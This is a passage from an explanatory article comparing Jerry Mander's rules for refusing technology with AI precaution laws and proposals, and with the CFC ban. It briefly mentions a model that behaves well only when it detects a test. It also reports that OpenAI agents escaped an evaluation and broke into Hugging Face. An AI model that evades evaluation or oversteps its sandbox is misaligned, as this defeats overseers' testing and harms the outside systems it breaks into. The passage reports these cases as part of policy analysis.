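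His strongest precedent is the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use, and later agreements ended almost all production. People still know how to make CFCs, so a society can refuse a technology without forgetting it. But conditions favoured this ban. Companies could develop substitutes that did the same job, so consumers gave up very little. Scientists could also detect cheating by sampling the air, and in 2018 they reported emissions that they later traced largely to eastern China. AI has no obvious substitute that its users would accept as equivalent, and air samples can't reveal that someone is training a model.

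Heinberg's other precedent is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 and, he says, banned most guns. Historians have found that villagers kept many guns, largely to scare animals away from crops, so the shoguns strictly controlled guns rather than banned them. The shoguns also had advantages that no government has with AI. They had ended the civil wars, they dominated their domestic rivals, and they faced little military pressure from abroad. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan began to rearm with modern weapons. A country that gave up AI today would be like the neighbourhood group that refuses computers while the company keeps them.

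A small group can refuse a technology more easily than a whole society can, because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Barbour points out that the Amish, a Christian community in North America, have rejected radio, television and cars and have still prospered as farmers. Their refusal did not stop other people from using cars, but refusing may be enough when a technology mostly harms its users. It would not be enough if AI is as dangerous as Heinberg thinks, because AI would also harm people who had refused it.

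### Talbott's criticism

Stephen Talbott, a writer on technology, thought in 1995 that Mander was as close to right as anyone could be while being "crucially, tragically wrong". Talbott accepts that technology is out of control and is destroying native cultures, but he argues that Mander overlooks the source of the machines' biases. People, especially under the influence of science, were dealing in abstractions, turning qualities into quantities and favouring efficient manipulation long before they built computers that do the same. They would "simply invent a new prison" if they destroyed the machines but kept these habits. By changing the habits, they could build different machines, contrary to Mander's claim that many technologies have a fixed bias.

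Talbott also thinks Mander's rejection of technology is a refusal of responsibility, because people already have the power to destroy the earth and must learn to use that power for healing. Even the most reverent gardener, he argues, has to invent tools. He admits that taming technology seems almost unthinkable, but says turning away from it is no more likely.

The best reply is that machines also create habits. Talbott himself retells Mander's story of a 1950s neighbourhood that gathered around its only television set until each family bought its own, and eventually each person watched alone. Nobody had to want a solitary life for this to happen. If a machine can produce a habit, removing the machine may be one way to change the habit. Some biases would also remain however much people's attitudes changed, since even a very wise society would have to guard its plutonium.

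The history of CFCs partly supports each of them. Governments stopped a harmful technology without waiting for chemists to think differently about nature. However, much as Talbott would have predicted, companies replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons as well.

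## The rules compared with precaution in AI governance

The idea behind rule 2 has reached AI policy, but apparently not through Mander, whom no AI law or policy paper seems to cite. The nearest link is Singer, who advised towns to apply his 2014 list when deciding whether to permit a data center. Writers who argue for precaution in AI usually draw on environmental law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, starts from the Rio Declaration and the Stockholm Declaration of 1972.

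A legislature that wanted to apply rule 2 to AI would have to decide who must provide evidence, what it must show, who judges it, and what happens if it falls short. Existing laws and proposals differ widely on these points.

### Proof before release

The Hawaii Legislature's 2024 bill *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (SB 2572) is probably the closest anyone has come to writing rule 2 into AI law. It would have set up a state office to regulate AI under the precautionary principle. It would also have barred anyone from deploying an AI product in Hawaii without submitting "affirmative proof establishing the product's safety".

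Under one part of the bill's definition of the precautionary principle, speculative evidence of a "substantial possible risk" to people or the environment is enough to make regulation compulsory. This is almost word for word how Sunstein summarised the strong version of the principle in order to attack it. The drafters added "substantial" and left out his remark about accepting high economic costs.

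The drafters made clear who had to supply proof, but not what would count as proof. Their definition required innovators to show that an innovation "does not cause harm", but set no threshold. A later clause demanded more from riskier products without specifying how much more. The heading of the central clause mentions "prior written approval", yet the text below it only requires a company to submit its proof, so a company might have complied by submitting a weak study. Violators would have paid a daily fine, but the drafters left the amount blank.

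The bill also used a broad federal definition of AI, which covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations. Travis Mandel, a computer scientist at the University of Hawaii at Hilo, objected that the bill gave developers no way to prove safety. He added in the University of Hawaii's *Legislature tackles artificial intelligence* that students would seem to need written approval for each AI project. The state's chief information officer, Murdock (2024), also opposed the bill. Two Senate committees deferred it on 15 February 2024, according to *Relating To Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on the bill tracker Plural Policy. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a nearly identical bill, still left the amount of the fine blank.

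*Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, gives a better account of what developers should prove. It proposes that developers of high-risk AI present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds chosen by a regulator. Some of the evidence would concern the model's behavior, internal workings and training. The rest would concern the company itself, including its information security and emergency plans.

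Evidence from inside the model matters because a model might behave well only when it detects a test, in which case the regulator could learn nothing from a pass. Researchers cannot yet read a model's internals well enough to rule this out. Still, a developer could in principle meet a risk threshold, but not a standard of "does not cause harm." The regulator would have to choose the threshold, and nobody can reliably measure the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe.

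Congress now has a bill with a similar default. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

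Hashim and colleagues consider a rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, stronger overall. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. But on the burden of proof alone, MONITOR looks closer to rule 2. Under MONITOR, a model stays unreleased if the regulator does nothing, whereas under SAFE the Commerce Secretary apparently has to act to block a dangerous one.

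A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, contains no binding federal safety standards. Under the original version, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a private verifier had found too dangerous to release. That would presumably put the burden back on the government, which would have to persuade a judge.

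None of the three bills is law, and any of them would depend on the quality of the evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar federal framework, notes that a requirement to test before release constrains companies only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs to examine, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Independence matters under rule 1 because, if companies choose and pay their own verifiers, the public has reason to be sceptical of the verifiers as well as the companies.

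### Tiers, voluntary review and reporting

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the free-market think tank AEI, traces this approach to the precautionary principle in the EU's treaties and describes the high-risk process as testing and approval. That makes the process sound stricter than it is, because most makers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, though authorities can later fine them or order them to withdraw a product.

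AEI also describes a proposed companion directive on liability. After harm occurred, courts would in some cases have presumed the operator at fault unless it could prove it had taken due care. The directive would have applied Mander's presumption after the damage instead of before it. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Most of the high-risk duties have yet to begin. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed many of them. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and systems built into products until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards before the duties applied. Under rule 2, a company with no standard to meet would have to wait to sell its product, but in the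 EU it can sell the product before the duty applies.

The same amendment moved faster on undisputed harms. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which comes before public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so developers are not formally required to show anything.

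Events soon made the review look less voluntary. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, on 12 June, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center is a progressive think tank and a political opponent of the administration, but Hashim and colleagues also think MONITOR would in effect formalise current practice.

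If this is licensing, nobody outside the process knows what a developer has to show. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August and kept it secret. Mander wanted society to be able to refuse a technology, but he wanted that decision to follow a public debate.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies have since agreed, under a separate accord with the White House, to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

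State laws are binding but require less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers statutes in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, where fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

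Under SB 53 each large developer writes its own safety framework, so California can punish a company for breaking its promises but has little power to punish it for making weak ones. Such laws serve rule 1 better than rule 2, because they give the public something besides advertising to judge a company by. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as an emerging consensus, though OpenAI itself had earlier called for licensing. The December bills suggest that the consensus may not last.

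| Measure | Who must show something | What they must show | Who judges | If they fail to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii bill (deferred) | Anyone deploying AI | "Affirmative proof" of safety | A state office, with unclear power to approve | Daily fine, amount blank |
| Affirmative safety (2024 proposal) | Developers of high-risk AI | Risks below set thresholds | Regulator | They may not proceed |
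| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | Enough to win approval | Regulator, relying on independent testers | No release |
| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Makers of systems for listed uses | Compliance with the Act | Mostly the maker | Fines or withdrawal |
| US review of June 2026 | Nobody, formally | Unpublished | Security agencies | Formally nothing; in practice, perhaps delay |
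| SB 53 and RAISE | Large frontier developers | A safety framework and incident reports | The developer sets the framework; the state enforces | Fines |

Most of these duties begin when a company releases a model, which can be too late. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes how OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The advocacy group ARI, writing with a coalition of others, asked the Senate for examinations before companies deploy models internally as well as externally (ARI, 2026), which the SAFE AI Act would require. Examiners would also need secure places to test, since a model can cause harm during the examination itself.

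### Whether anyone can prove safety

Mandel's complaint applies well beyond Hawaii. The Washington Examiner piece argues for private verifiers partly because the necessary tests "don't exist yet". Without them, a law requiring proof would amount to a ban. *Accountability of Generative AI* (2025) contrasts new medicines, which companies may not distribute before clinical trials, with generative AI, for which society has not agreed how far precaution should go. Medicines are also easier to test, because a trial covers particular treatments for particular patients, while a general-purpose model has no fixed use.

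A regulator can sometimes narrow a question about a technology until evidence can answer it. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot roughly follows Mander's rule that a technology should be assumed guilty until proven innocent, but it loosens oversight in stages as the AI's record grows.

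The numbers show how much such a record can prove. If the AI makes a serious error with a fraction p of patients, and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors among n patients is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A clean record therefore suggests an error rate below about 3% after 100 patients and below about 0.6% after 500, provided that the reviewers notice errors and later patients resemble the early ones. An error that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of not occurring in the first 500. Utah can probably accept that risk, because a badly chosen acne cream rarely does lasting damage. The same record would be very weak evidence of safety for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

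### Delay, uses and resilience

*AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacks the Hawaii bill for the harm that delay would cause. It quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1988 that making new things harder to try leaves old hazards in place. For instance, AI might speed up the discovery of medicines, and patients would suffer if regulation delayed it. The article also cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who wants regulators to treat algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty" and act on evidence of actual harm, largely through existing law.

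Wildavsky's point is good, but how much is lost depends on the length of the delay. OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the reported clearance, whereas testing a new drug takes years. A two-week delay is worthwhile if officials find a serious danger in that time, but the American review is secret, so it is impossible to tell whether they did. Thierer's alternative works for harms that appear quickly and that courts can compensate, but it works badly for slow or irreversible ones.

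AEI's 2024 paper makes a different objection, arguing that regulators designed their risk frameworks for older AI systems that analysed large data sets, and that general-purpose language models need case-by-case rules for specific applications. Utah's pilot supports this, since a trial of everything a language model might do could not have been as clear. However, rules for an application such as hospital software rely on people seeking approval, which a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers would not do. A model has dangerous abilities of that kind before anyone chooses an application, so they need rules that apply to the model itself. A regulator can use both kinds of rules, as the EU does by adding separate duties for general-purpose models.

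Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less faith in approval requirements. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by repairing software before attackers exploit it. Resilience has a clear advantage over approval, because one country's approval rules cannot stop models from another.

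The two can also work together. The June order tells agencies to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and it provides for trusted partners to use powerful models early to strengthen critical infrastructure. A short delay before public release gives defenders time to prepare. The delay helps more with hacking, where people can patch the software, than with harms that nobody knows how to undo.

### Who benefits, and who can refuse

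Nearly all these measures concern safety. A model could pass every test in them and still shift power from individuals to large institutions, which was Mander's complaint about computers. The Hawaii bill went a little further. It aimed to put public welfare before private gain, and it would have directed the new office to cooperate with indigenous groups, among others, when assessing risks, though those groups would have had no power to refuse.

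*Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology* (2025) is much closer to Mander's later rules. It draws partly on indigenous thought, and calls for people to share a technology's burdens and benefits equally and for communities to determine their own future. It presents its principles as questions for reflection, much as Mander presented attitudes, and neither approach requires anyone to respond.

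Campaigns against data centers come closest to applying rules 5 to 7 in practice. A town can often refuse a data center, even though it cannot refuse the language models that run there. Mander's rule 6 connects the two, because the models depend on the data center's power lines and water supply. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data center after residents objected to its demand for water and electricity. The objections did not stop the project. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, but changed the design to use less water.

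*White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has advocated a national moratorium on building data centers. A national moratorium would prevent companies from moving to the next county. When Sanders called for it in December 2025, he argued that it would give democracy time to catch up. He also argued that it would help spread the benefits beyond the richest 1%, which is very close to rule 5.

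A moratorium is a crude way to apply the rule, though. It would stop a data center that serves hospitals along with one that serves advertisers, and companies could still build abroad. Local votes usually exclude some of the people a data center's AI affects. Residents may reject the building because of its noise while using the AI every day, or welcome it for the tax revenue while people elsewhere lose their jobs to it.
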